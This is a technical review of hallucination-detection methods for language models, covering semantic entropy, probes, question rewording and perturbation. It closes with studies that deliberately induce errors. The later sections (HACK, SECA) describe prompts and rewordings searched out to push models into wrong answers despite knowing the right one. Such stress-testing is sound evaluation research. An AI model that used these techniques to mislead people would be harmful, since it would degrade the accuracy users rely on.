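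In a simplified example, two questions test the claim that the composer was born in Leeds in 1931. When asked where she was born, the model gives Leeds three times. With the original Leeds, all four answers agree, so the entropy is 0. When asked for the year, it gives 1931, 1934 and 1928. With the original 1931, these form groups of two, one and one, and the entropy is 1.04, compared with a maximum of log 4, or 1.39, for four answers. The claim's score is the average, 0.52. Like a SelfCheckGPT score, it doesn't show which part of the claim is doubtful.

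For the test, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but not much other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which Farquhar and colleagues judged 45 to be false. Checking the claims took 2,700 short answers, with six questions per claim and three answers per question, not counting the calls used to write the questions. GPT-4 often declined to answer, so the software set the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". The software also grouped answers more loosely, requiring only that one answer entail the other and that neither contradict the other.

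The discrete version of semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True) and a prompt that asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. It also had the best rejection accuracy until the system had refused about 20% of the claims, after which P(True) was slightly better. With 45 false claims and 105 true ones, an AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so a test this small can establish only large differences. Farquhar and colleagues say the main source of mistakes is the questions, some of which don't address the main point of the claim they are supposed to test.

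### Why few samples understate the entropy

If a model gives a particular answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The discrete formula then assigns that answer zero probability and divides its 5% among the answers that appeared. This makes the distribution look more concentrated than it is, so the estimated entropy is too low on average.

Suppose that a model gives two answers equally often, so the true entropy is log 2, or 0.69, and we estimate it from two samples. Half the time, the samples agree and the estimate is 0; otherwise, they differ and the estimate is 0.69. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true value. An estimate from M samples also can't exceed log M. Ten samples from a model with 100 equally likely answers can give at most 2.30, although the true entropy is 4.61.

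The semantic entropy estimate is exact when a model always gives the same answer, but too low when its answers vary. Some questions on which the model is unsure therefore get a score of 0, the same as questions on which it is certain. This uneven error matters because AUROC depends only on how the questions are ranked, which an equal error on every question would not change.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers have to estimate how many species they haven't seen. Many species with a single sighting suggest that more remain undiscovered. If f₁ of the groups contain only one answer each, the estimated coverage of n samples is

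C = 1 − f₁ / n.

In the composer example, only 1928 occurs once, so C is 0.9. Three observed meanings divided by 0.9 give an estimated total of 3.3. The corrected entropy is

H = −Σ C pᵢ log(C pᵢ) / (1 − (1 − C pᵢ)ⁿ).

Multiplying each share pᵢ by C leaves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the probability that a meaning with the reduced share appears at least once in n samples. Dividing by it gives rare meanings more weight, to make up for similar ones missing from the samples. For the composer, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06. Ten identical answers still give 0, since no group contains just one answer.

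The coverage formula fails when all ten answers differ, because C is then 0. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with another estimate of the number of meanings, which they compute from the entailment probabilities between pairs of answers.

McCabe and colleagues tested their estimate on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions, using the entropy from 100 samples as the reference. At ten samples, their estimate had a lower mean squared error than the discrete formula in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Gemma-2 on BioASQ, the error fell from 1.64 to 0.78. The square root of 0.78 is 0.88, so the typical estimate was still off by about as much as the whole entropy in the composer example. They don't report how many samples this improvement would save.

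The more accurate version of semantic entropy also detected wrong answers better than the other versions. The estimated number of meanings, which doesn't require calculating entropy, did better still. This may be because a single answer in ten with a different meaning raises the count by one but raises the entropy only slightly.

Both quantities can also be high when every answer is correct. One of McCabe and colleagues' datasets consists of 131 questions that each have many acceptable answers, up to 722 in one case. A model that knows the subject well can give ten different correct answers to such a question, and its semantic entropy will be as high as if it had invented all ten.

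### Getting the same result from fewer samples

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) treats the entropy as unknown and updates a probability distribution over its possible values with each sample. After two identical answers, the discrete formula gives 0, as if the model were certain. If there are two possible meanings and every split of probability between them is equally likely beforehand, the basic Bayesian formula gives 0.46 after two identical answers and 0.25 after ten, because more matching samples are stronger evidence of low entropy.

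Their full method also uses the probabilities of the sampled answers. If a model wrote "Paris" with a probability of 0.95, the meaning Paris must have at least that probability, because other wordings can only add to it. If there is only one other possible meaning, the entropy can't exceed 0.20. So even a single sample is informative, although there is nothing to compare it with. In practice the number of possible meanings is unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues use 200 training questions to estimate how often each number occurs. The software can also keep sampling answers to a question until its estimate of the entropy is precise enough, which leaves more samples for difficult questions.

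On average, the Bayesian estimate needed 59% of the samples that the original estimates needed for the same AUROC. Its advantage is largest when there are few samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, it raised the AUROC over that of the discrete formula from 0.670 to 0.737 with two samples per question, and from 0.734 to 0.763 with five. But with two samples, it didn't always beat other methods. With Mistral-Small-24B, the probability of a single answer had a higher AUROC on SQuAD (0.698 against 0.667), as did P(True) on NQ-Open (0.731 against 0.705).

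Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, use a similar Bayesian estimate and stopping rule, but they also change how they generate samples, because ordinary sampling may keep producing the same likely answer. Their software looks for the tokens that matter most to an answer's meaning by removing each one in turn and measuring how much the meaning changes. It then replaces an important token with one of the model's three next most likely choices and lets the model continue the answer. This produces unlikely answers more often than ordinary sampling would, so the software gives each one a lower weight. The method doesn't need training questions, because it estimates the number of possible meanings from the token probabilities of an initial answer.

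Sun and colleagues report that their method needs about 50% fewer samples when few samples are allowed. With two samples, its AUROC averages 0.80 over three models and four sets of questions, a relative improvement of 12.6% over the 0.71 of the best earlier method in their comparison. Ordinary semantic entropy also averages 0.80 in their tests, but with five samples. They did not test Ciosek and colleagues' method, so we can't tell from these results how much better their newer method is.

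Their definition of an error may also inflate the scores of every method that measures disagreement. They drew three answers to each question and counted it as hallucinated if any answer was wrong. A question that the model answers correctly twice and incorrectly once therefore counts as an error, and its answers also disagree. By this standard, Llama-2-7B hallucinated on 98.5% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, so the AUROC of 0.895 there depends on the few questions it got right all three times.

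Both Bayesian methods require token probabilities, and Sun and colleagues' method also requires the user to force a particular token into an answer. A user who sees only the text can apply the coverage correction but neither Bayesian method.

### Predicting the entropy from one answer

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid repeated sampling once they have trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. To train the probe, they have the model answer each question once and store its activations at one layer and one token. They then sample ten more answers to each question at temperature 1 and compute the discrete semantic entropy of those answers. They split the questions into high and low entropy at the threshold that keeps the values within each group as close together as possible. The probe, a logistic regression, learns to predict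 a question's group from the stored activations.

Training the probe therefore requires questions and computing time, but no answer key. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation to each answer. It can also predict whether the answers would vary before the model has written anything, using the activations at the last token of the question.

Older probes predict correctness directly, but they must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong. Kossen and colleagues argue that entropy should be easier to find in the activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world. In their experiments with Llama, Mistral and Phi-3 models, the entropy probes generalized better to new sets of questions than probes trained on correctness. They did not perform as well as the sampling methods, which need about ten times as much computation.

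An entropy probe also inherits semantic entropy's inability to detect repeated errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, that question is labeled low-entropy in the training data, just like a question the model consistently answers correctly. Training a probe on correctness would at least label it as an error. More recent work by some of the same researchers targets factuality directly. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues report that probes on a single long answer perform comparably to methods that draw many samples.

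## Rewording the question to expose errors that resampling misses

Resampling draws new answers to the same wording of a question, so if that wording leads a model to a wrong answer, every sample may contain the same error. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that self-consistency, or agreement among a model's answers to one question, is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth.

Consistency across samples is neither sufficient nor necessary for an answer to be correct. When asked whether pi is smaller than 3.2, ChatGPT consistently gave the wrong answer, even though pi is about 3.14. When asked whether a certain US state had ever had a senator who went to a certain college, it answered correctly at temperature 0, but several samples at a higher temperature were wrong. A user who relied on resampling would trust the false answer about pi and doubt the true one about the senator.

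Rewording can help with the first kind of failure. When Zhang and colleagues asked "Is 3691 a prime number?", GPT-3.5 answered No three times, wrongly giving 7 and 13 or 7 and 19 as divisors. The number is prime, and the model answered correctly when they asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" and when they reworded the question in two other ways.

### Disagreement within a wording and between wordings

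Suppose that we write a question in five ways, and that the model always gives the same answer to any one wording. It answers A to three of them and B to the other two. However often we resample one wording, the entropy is 0. If we pool the answers to all five, it is

H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4) = 0.67 nats.

All of this disagreement comes from the wording. In most real cases, some of it will also come from the random draw, and we can separate the two parts:

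entropy of the pooled answers = average entropy within a wording + disagreement between wordings.

The last term is the mutual information between wording and answer, which measures how much the wording tells us about which answer to expect. These three invented cases have the same pooled entropy:

| Answers to three of the wordings | Answers to the other two | Pooled | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
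| always A | always B | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| A 80%, B 20% | A 30%, B 70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| A 60%, B 40% | A 60%, B 40% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

In the last case, a user learns as much from resampling one wording as from trying all five. In the first, resampling reveals nothing.

Separating the two parts takes several answers to each wording. With only one answer to each, the entropy within a wording is always 0, so all the disagreement seems to come from the wording. Two answers to each aren't enough either. If a model gives each of two different answers half the time, whatever the wording, the true disagreement between wordings is 0. But ten answers, two to each of five wordings, would on average give a pooled entropy of 0.64 and an entropy within a wording of only 0.35. The apparent disagreement of 0.29 between wordings comes from the small samples.

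Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, use the same split but replace entropy with the variance of the answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning), so that answers can count as partly similar. They measure how sensitive a model is to phrasing by dividing the variance between wordings by the total variance. On 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they also compared six answers to one wording with one answer to each of six wordings. They report that using several wordings made uncertainty a better predictor of errors without reducing accuracy. This is good evidence for rewording because both methods drew the same number of answers, although writing the new wordings takes some extra computation.

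Rewording doesn't always add much variety beyond what resampling produces. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a test with 42 models, 30 queries and several paraphrases of each query. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to different paraphrases. But similarity doesn't measure truth, and rewording can reverse the answers to a few questions while barely changing the average.

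### How SAC3 compares questions and answers

SAC3, a method by Zhang and colleagues, starts with a question and the answer the user wants to check. A language model rephrases the question k times and then compares each version with the original. The software discards any version that this model classifies as different in meaning, and the model under test answers the rest.

The next step compares whole question-answer pairs, because opposite words can express the same claim. "Yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "No" to "Does 3691 have any factors besides 1 and itself?" A language model reads the original pair and a new pair and decides whether they are equivalent. An equivalent pair counts as 0 and any other pair as 1, so the score is the share of new pairs that don't match the original:

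S_Q = the mean of these values over all answers to the reworded questions.

A second model can answer the original question (giving S_M) and the reworded ones (giving S_QM). The combined score is

S_all = S_Q + λ(S_M + S_QM),

where λ is the weight given to the second model, normally 1.

In the main experiments, GPT-3.5 answered each of ten reworded questions once. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers to the original question at temperature 1 and checked them in the same way. They used four sets of questions. One asked whether each of 500 numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and another asked 500 questions about senators and their colleges. Zhang and colleagues wrote the false answers for these two sets from a template. The other two sets were 250 examples each from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and NQ-Open. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers for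 these sets, and people labelled them. The table gives the AUROC.

| Questions | Source of the false answers | Resampling | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | template | 0.659 | 0.994 |
| Senators | template | 0.561 | 0.997 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| NQ-Open | GPT-3.5 | 0.705 | 0.772 |

The first two results are less impressive than they look. Every number in the first set is prime, so the correct answer is always Yes. A model that answered Yes to every reworded question about primes would separate true answers from false ones perfectly, even if it couldn't tell whether a number is prime. Zhang and colleagues would have needed to include some composite numbers to rule this out. The senator questions have the same problem, since the correct answer is always No.

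Zhang and colleagues kept only the false answers and flagged any that scored above 0.5. On questions about senators, rewording with GPT-3.5 caught 97.0% of these false answers, while resampling caught 29.6%. With GPT-4, rewording was only 61.6% accurate on the senator questions, so the near-perfect results with GPT-3.5 don't carry over even to another model from the same company.

The AUROC improvement of about 0.07 on HotpotQA and NQ-Open is better evidence that rewording helps detect natural errors. With 250 examples, an AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 if half the answers are false, but the improvement was similar on both datasets. Adding Guanaco-33B as a second model raised the AUROC on HotpotQA to 0.870 but left it at 0.772 on NQ-Open. Each additional wording helped less after about five, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that two to four are enough in practice.

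### Adding denials to the rewordings

A user can also reword the model's answer and ask whether it is still true. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) does this with a technique from software testing. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's output should change when its input changes in a particular way. Testers can use this rule to find faults without knowing the correct output.

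In the MetaQA method, the model first gives a short answer, such as "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan". It then writes several statements that mean the same thing and several that deny it, such as "The most popular sport in Japan is not baseball", and judges each one separately with Yes, No or Not sure. If the original answer is true, the model should accept the rewordings and reject the denials. Each failure to do so raises the hallucination score, which is an average over all the statements.

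The denials expose a model that tends to agree with everything, because it would accept them as well as the rewordings. However, a model that firmly holds a false belief can still pass the test by accepting every rewording and rejecting every denial.

In one legal example, ChatGPT repeated its false answer in most samples, so SelfCheckGPT gave the answer a hallucination score of only 0.1. MetaQA gave the same answer a score of 1.0. Yang and colleagues report that MetaQA's F1 score was 0.154 to 0.368 higher than SelfCheckGPT's across three sets of questions and four models. For Mistral-7B, the average F1 score was 0.435 with MetaQA and 0.205 with SelfCheckGPT.

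Neither of those averages is high. Mistral-7B answered 51% of the HotpotQA questions incorrectly, so a detector that flagged every answer there would have an F1 score of 0.68. An F1 score also depends on the threshold for flagging an answer, so SelfCheckGPT's low score may partly reflect an unsuitable threshold rather than a poor ranking of the answers.

### Semantic entropy over several wordings

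Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, combine rewording with semantic entropy. They write three versions of each question, draw eight answers to each at temperature 0.8, group all 24 by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. They also change how the answers are grouped. Their software first merges identical answers and those with very similar embeddings, then uses an entailment classifier for the rest and reconsiders the borderline cases.

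The two changes were tested separately, so we can see how much each contributes. The table shows the AUROC on 500 questions from each dataset.

| Questions and model | Semantic entropy | With rewording | With new grouping | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with passages, Llama3-8B | 0.614 | 0.547 | 0.730 | 0.711 |
| SQuAD with passages, Qwen3-14B | 0.533 | 0.575 | 0.706 | 0.705 |
| SQuAD without passages, Llama3-8B | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.801 | 0.806 |
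| SQuAD without passages, Qwen3-14B | 0.669 | 0.633 | 0.701 | 0.754 |
| TriviaQA, Llama3-8B | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.887 |

Rewording the question and using the new grouping together raise the average AUROC from 0.705 to 0.789. The new grouping alone raises it to 0.774, while rewording alone lowers it slightly, to 0.696, and makes detection worse in three of the six tests. When combined with the new grouping, rewording adds about 0.05 in each of the two Qwen3-14B tests without passages, but in the other four tests it adds almost nothing or lowers AUROC. Rewording alone may hurt because it produces answers in more varied forms, which the ordinary grouping wrongly counts as different meanings.

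Cox and colleagues' results are therefore more favourable to rewording than these. At the very least, the overall gain of Semantic Reformulation Entropy over semantic entropy doesn't measure what rewording contributes.

### New questions about single facts

The check of key facts in *Consistency Is the Key* also changes the question, but it asks a separate question about each fact in a response. Software picks out names, dates and other entities, and a small language model writes a question for each one that has that entity as its answer. The model under test answers these questions at a low temperature, and GPT-4.1-mini compares the answers with the original facts.

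Suppose a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked for the years, the model gives 1978, 1986 and 2022. The user learns that the years are doubtful, while "Argentina" and "World Cup" pass the check.

Facts that pass this comparison go through a second check, which still counts a fact as hallucinated if the probabilities of the five most likely tokens are too close to equal. For Llama 3.1 on NQ-Open, this raised the AUC-PR from 0.66 to 0.73, so some of the method's success comes from token probabilities. For Qwen2.5, the increase was only from 0.79 to 0.80. The choice of facts seems to matter little, since questions about randomly chosen words worked almost as well as questions about named entities.

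Across three sets of questions and two models, the full method beat SelfCheckGPT's prompting version in three of six comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. It needed an average of 3.8 calls on NQ-Open, whereas SelfCheckGPT used 20 samples.

The same tests included SAC3's rewording score, which did worse than SelfCheckGPT's prompting version in five of the six comparisons. SAC3 had only five samples per question, which favoured SelfCheckGPT. Still, the results raise doubts about how much rewording improves on a strong version of resampling, as opposed to the resampling baseline in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

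### Disturbing the model's internal representation

With an open model, researchers can perturb a question without changing its words. Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within*, add random noise to the embeddings of key entities in the question, such as "Mucinex" in a question about what Mucinex treats. They keep the answer fixed and measure how much the noise changes the model's next-token probabilities at each point in the answer.

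A reworded question still contains the information needed to answer it, so a correct answer should stay the same. Noise on "Mucinex" hides some of that information, so an answer that depends on knowledge of Mucinex should become less likely. An invented answer depends less on that information, which is why a small change in probability is suspicious.

In a pilot study, Lee and colleagues measured the change with KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. It averaged 0.92 for 12 correct answers and 0.21 for 12 answers about things that don't exist. But it averaged 1.36 for a third set of 12 answers, in which the model made a false claim despite having relevant knowledge. The full method, SHINE, therefore also checks whether the noise makes the answer's tokens more likely, which happened more often with these false claims. If the result is unclear, SHINE uses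 SelfCheckGPT.

SHINE can catch errors that resampling misses. When asked which tennis player is Melanie Molitor's child, Llama 2 named Serena Williams in all ten answers. Every other method in the comparison accepted this answer, but SHINE flagged it as fabricated because its knowledge score was 0.04, far below the threshold of about 1.

On a set that included questions about fictional things, SHINE detected 91% of Llama 2's fabrications, while SelfCheckGPT detected 18%. On TriviaQA, however, SHINE's mean accuracy was less than one percentage point higher than SelfCheckGPT's for each of four models. SHINE's large advantage therefore seems to depend on questions about things that don't exist.

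Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Shaking to Reveal*, follow the answer with a sentence meant to change its tone but not its meaning. They compare the model's activations with and without this sentence, and treat a larger shift as a sign that the answer is true. They argue that the model's representation of a fact it has learned depends closely on the input, so extra text disturbs it more.

They train two small networks on 100 labelled answers. One adjusts the embeddings of the added sentence, and the other, called the encoder, converts the activations into a form that makes the shifts easier to compare. With Llama-3-8B, the AUROC averaged 0.754 over four sets of questions, compared with 0.717 for an ordinary hidden-state probe and 0.666 for SelfCheckGPT.

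The training is designed to make the shift large for true answers and small for false ones, so this result doesn't show that true answers naturally shift more. Without the encoder, the average AUROC fell to 0.658. Training also changes the added sentence's embeddings, which may no longer correspond to real words, so nobody can read the final version to check that it's still neutral.

### When a changed answer is a false alarm

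If a model gives incompatible answers to equivalent questions, at least one answer must be false, though we can't tell which from the conflict alone. The same is true of the contradictions that Mündler and colleagues looked for. This is the best argument for rewording, but it only holds if the questions are equivalent, and the methods differ in how they check equivalence.

Zhang and colleagues ask a language model whether two questions are equivalent. This can catch a change of meaning, but the model may make mistakes. Tong and colleagues keep a rewording if the similarity between its sentence embedding and the original's is between 0.6 and 0.95. The upper limit removes near-copies. Questions about the winner and the loser of the same match would probably also fall within this range, despite having different answers. Yang and colleagues prompt the model not to add information and give it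 examples of a correct rewording and a correct denial. In *Consistency Is the Key*, the small model that writes the questions sometimes produces an ambiguous one, such as "Who was the building named after?" without saying which building.

Some questions can't be reworded. *Inv-Entropy* (2025), which tests another perturbation method, removed questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?" and purely mathematical expressions. In multiple-choice questions, the options may influence how a model rewords the question, so *Just rephrase it!* (2024) describes prompts that hide them. The results of such tests therefore apply mainly to questions that are easy to reword.

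Even a perfect paraphrase can be harder to answer than the original question. *Dissecting Paraphrases* (2024) reports an experiment in which three older language models filled in missing facts in sentences of varying complexity. In complex sentences, the models recalled only 85% to 86% of the facts they had supplied in simple ones. Current models may cope better with complex sentences, but users can reduce the risk of false alarms by keeping rewordings simple and not treating a single changed answer as proof of an error.

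A change in the answer can also be too minor or too vague to count against the original. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 claimed that a senator from North Dakota had gone to MIT. When they reworded the question, it replied that it wasn't aware of any such senator, and SAC3 counted this as disagreement. The original claim was false, so SAC3 was right to flag it, but the same cautious reply would also have counted against a true claim. *Consistency Is the Key* describes a response that correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but gave a wrong construction date. The paper's method flagged the whole response, and the test counted this as a false alarm because the user had only asked for the name, although a user who cares about every detail would want the error flagged.

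Researchers also differ on what it means when different wordings of a question get different answers. Cox and colleagues call this disagreement epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and interpret it as a sign that the model has learned particular strings of words rather than their meaning. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) assigns disagreement between interpretations of a question to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes disagreement among paraphrases to ambiguity in the input, and measures gaps in knowledge separately by comparing different versions of a model. If a question is ambiguous, a changed answer calls for clarifying the question, since both answers may be correct.

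Few of these studies report how often their methods flag correct answers. Lee and colleagues found that, for Llama 2 on the set with fictional subjects, SHINE flagged 27% of correct answers, compared with 13% for SelfCheckGPT. SHINE caught about 89% of false answers, averaged across the two kinds. If one answer in ten were false in ordinary use and these rates stayed the same, nearly three quarters of the answers SHINE flagged would be correct.

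## Prompts that make hallucinations more or less likely

Researchers who study rare errors have to check many correct answers to find them. If a model gets 2% of its answers wrong, they have to check about 5,000 to collect 100 errors. If they can change the conditions so that it gets 80% wrong, they need to check only 125. This reduction in checking is the main argument for inducing errors, and the argument is stronger when the change that induces the errors also makes them easier to label.

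Researchers also change prompts to try to reduce errors, for example by telling a model not to make anything up. Whether a prompt is meant to produce more errors or fewer, a change in the error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what else changed with it.

### Withholding the passage that contains the answer

PsiloQA gets more errors, and makes them easy to label, by withholding source passages from the models it tests. Rykov and colleagues took Wikipedia passages in 14 languages and had GPT-4o write three questions of varying difficulty about each one, with correct answers. They then put the questions to 24 models without the passages. GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the passage and the correct answer, and marked the words that conflicted with them.

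Labelling about 70,000 answers cost about $535, or less than a cent each. Rykov and colleagues estimate that labelling the question-answering part of RAGTruth by hand cost roughly $3,000, or about 50 cents for each of its 5,934 answers. To check GPT-4o's labels, they had three people mark the errors in 100 English answers. They measured the overlap between two sets of marks as the number of characters in both, divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 76.8% between two annotators and was 71.0% between GPT-4o's marks and the annotators' combined marks.

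About four in five of the answers in PsiloQA contain an error. Rykov and colleagues removed refusals, so this isn't the rate at which the models fail without a passage. They also didn't ask the same questions with the passages supplied, so we can't tell from their data how much the missing passages raised the rate. The effect is probably large, since Farquhar and colleagues withheld passages because their models made too few errors with them.

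There is some evidence that errors induced in this way are useful for training. Rykov and colleagues trained one copy of a small classifier on the English part of PsiloQA and another on the questions in RAGTruth. They tested both on the English part of Mu-SHROOM, a set of models' own answers in which people marked the errors. The overlap with the human marks was 58.5% after training on PsiloQA and 40.3% after RAGTruth. However, PsiloQA has more than four times as many English examples, and its answers come from the same models as those in Mu-SHROOM. On two other test sets, the two versions scored within three percentage points of each other.

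### Selecting real questions that models tend to fail

Researchers can also leave the prompts as users wrote them and keep only the difficult ones. For *HaluEval-Wild*, Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) started with ShareGPT, a collection of about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. They looked for replies containing phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", which suggested that the query was difficult. They then trained a classifier to recognise similar queries, and it picked out 8,067.

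GPT-4 sorted these queries into five types, and people checked the results. The types were requests for information the model couldn't have, difficult reasoning problems, requests for inappropriate content, requests that involve images or sound, and queries that contain mistakes. Zhu and colleagues then gave the queries to Alpaca, an early and weak chat model, and discarded any that it answered without hallucinating. They stopped when they had 100 queries of each type.

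Users wrote all 500 queries, so the wording isn't artificial. But the selection favours certain failures, because it starts with queries that resemble ones ChatGPT declined or hedged on and keeps those that a much weaker model fails on.

To label the answers, GPT-4 wrote a reference answer to each query using five passages from a web search, then judged whether another model's answer was consistent with that reference. Three experts checked 20 examples and found hallucinations in four of GPT-4's answers (20%) when it wrote without the search results and in one (5%) when it wrote with them. Because the sample was so small, the check gives only a rough idea of how reliable the references are.

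The hallucination rate ranged from 18.6% for GPT-4-Turbo to 99.2% for Alpaca, with the three Llama 2 chat models between 55% and 60%. Alpaca's rate is so high because Zhu and colleagues kept only queries that it had failed. GPT-4-Turbo may have benefited because a closely related model wrote the references and judged the responses. Without a rate for unselected ShareGPT queries, we can't say how much the selection raised the rates. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their queries may not represent the full range of everyday use.

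A reply counted as free of hallucination if the model admitted it couldn't do what the user asked. This is sensible when a user asks a text-only model for a picture, but it also means a model could get a perfect score by declining all 500 queries.

### Changing the context around a question the model can answer

A model may get a question wrong because it doesn't know the answer, or it may give a wrong answer even though it has given the right one before. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) try to produce the second kind of error by keeping the question the same and changing the text before it. They first have to establish what each model knows.

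Simhi and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on short-answer questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They gave each model three sample questions with answers, then asked it the test question six times, once at temperature 0 and five times at 0.5. If all six answers matched the reference exactly, they assumed that the model knew the answer. If none did, they assumed that it didn't. They left out the 3% to 5% of questions in between. By this standard, the models knew the answers to about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and about a third of the Natural Questions.

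The models then answered the questions they knew under four conditions:

- The truthful condition uses ten instructions such as "Deliver answers that are both truthful and exact."
- The persona condition uses ten requests for help in the voices of different characters, including a nervous grandmother and a bartender.
- The Alice-Bob condition describes two students taking a difficult test. Bob, the weaker student, has to answer. He needs only half marks, and guessing is better than leaving a blank. The text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
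- The realistic condition is meant to resemble ordinary use. It includes requests such as "Could you help me with some tricky question?" and a standard instruction to a "knowledgeable assistant" to be clear and accurate.

The table gives the percentage of known questions that each model then answered incorrectly.

| Questions and model | Realistic | Truthful | Persona | Alice-Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
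| TriviaQA, Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Natural Questions, Gemma-2-9B | 7.1 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 13.9 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral-7B | 9.2 | 9.7 | 12.5 | 12.3 |

A model can make an error even after being told to be accurate. Llama first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after being asked for responses that are "truthful and meticulously accurate".

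The differences between the conditions are small. The story about Alice and Bob seems likely to encourage careless answers, yet its result is never more than 3.3 percentage points above that of the realistic condition. Most of the effect must therefore come from something that all four conditions share. This may be the number of sample questions, which fell from three in the knowledge test to one in every condition. When Simhi and colleagues checked the stability of the knowledge test, removing the sample questions changed the classification of about a fifth of the questions. A control with one sample question and no added text would show how much of the effect comes from the wording.

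Error rates in the table also start at zero and can only rise, because Simhi and colleagues selected questions that the model had answered correctly six times. The same prompts might have led to correct answers on questions that the model had previously got wrong, but the table would not show this. The model may also have been unreliable on some of the selected questions from the start. If a model gives the right answer 80% of the time at temperature 0.5, all five samples will be correct in about a third of cases (0.8⁵).

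Errors despite knowledge are a small share of all errors by this measure. Llama met the criterion for knowing 66.0% of the TriviaQA answers and got 5.3% of those wrong in the truthful condition, which is 3.5% of all the questions. It never gave a correct answer to 30.6% of the questions. For Natural Questions, errors despite knowledge were 3.7% of all the questions, and Llama never gave a correct answer to 64.4%.

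Simhi and colleagues tested their division between known and unknown answers by steering the models. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations for correct and wrong answers, then added that difference to its activations while it answered. This can't supply a fact that the model never learned. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer, but only 5% to 7% of the others. The two groups seem to differ, although steering might work better on the first group because the right answer was already almost as likely as the wrong one.

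Requiring an exact match could have inflated the error rates, because it counts a correct answer in different words as an error. Simhi and colleagues read 40 of the apparent errors and found one such case. In later experiments, which allowed longer answers and included chat models, they used stricter filters and removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors, preferring to discard too many rather than too few.

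A change of prompt also changes which questions a model gets wrong. For any two of the four conditions, a model failed under both on only 29% to 47% of the questions it failed under at least one. Test sets built with different prompts would therefore contain rather different errors. But the errors have something in common inside the model, since a probe trained to detect them under one condition did less than five percentage points worse under another than one trained for that condition. This supports using induced errors, because it suggests that the exact prompt may not matter much for a detector that uses activations.

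### Whether anyone would write such a prompt

A failure caused by a prompt that no user would write may have little to do with errors in ordinary use. *SECA* (Liang, Peng et al., 2025) makes this objection to earlier methods of eliciting hallucinations. Some of these methods insert nonsense characters into a question. Others tell the model to answer falsely, so a false answer merely follows the instruction. Still others change the question, which can change the correct answer. For example, p has different values in 24 = 3p and 24 = 2p.

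Liang and colleagues therefore search for rewordings that make a particular wrong answer more likely. Each rewording must keep the original question's meaning and correct answer, and must read like something a person might write.

The tests used 347 multiple-choice questions for which every model gave the correct option the highest probability. The search succeeded on a question if, at least once in 30 tries, the model chose a wrong option and gave an explanation that was false or misrepresented the question. With Qwen-2.5-7B, it succeeded on about 10% of the original questions and 37% of the reworded ones. With a small Llama 3 model, the share rose from 48% to 80%. The rewordings were generally longer than the originals and used more varied vocabulary.

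These percentages are much higher than the chance of an error in any one answer. A model that is wrong 2% of the time has a 45% chance of being wrong at least once in 30 tries. If all the questions were equally difficult, the small Llama model's results would correspond to an error rate of about 2% per answer before rewording and 5% after. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true averages are higher, but we can't infer from a success rate of 80% that a reworded question usually gets a wrong answer.

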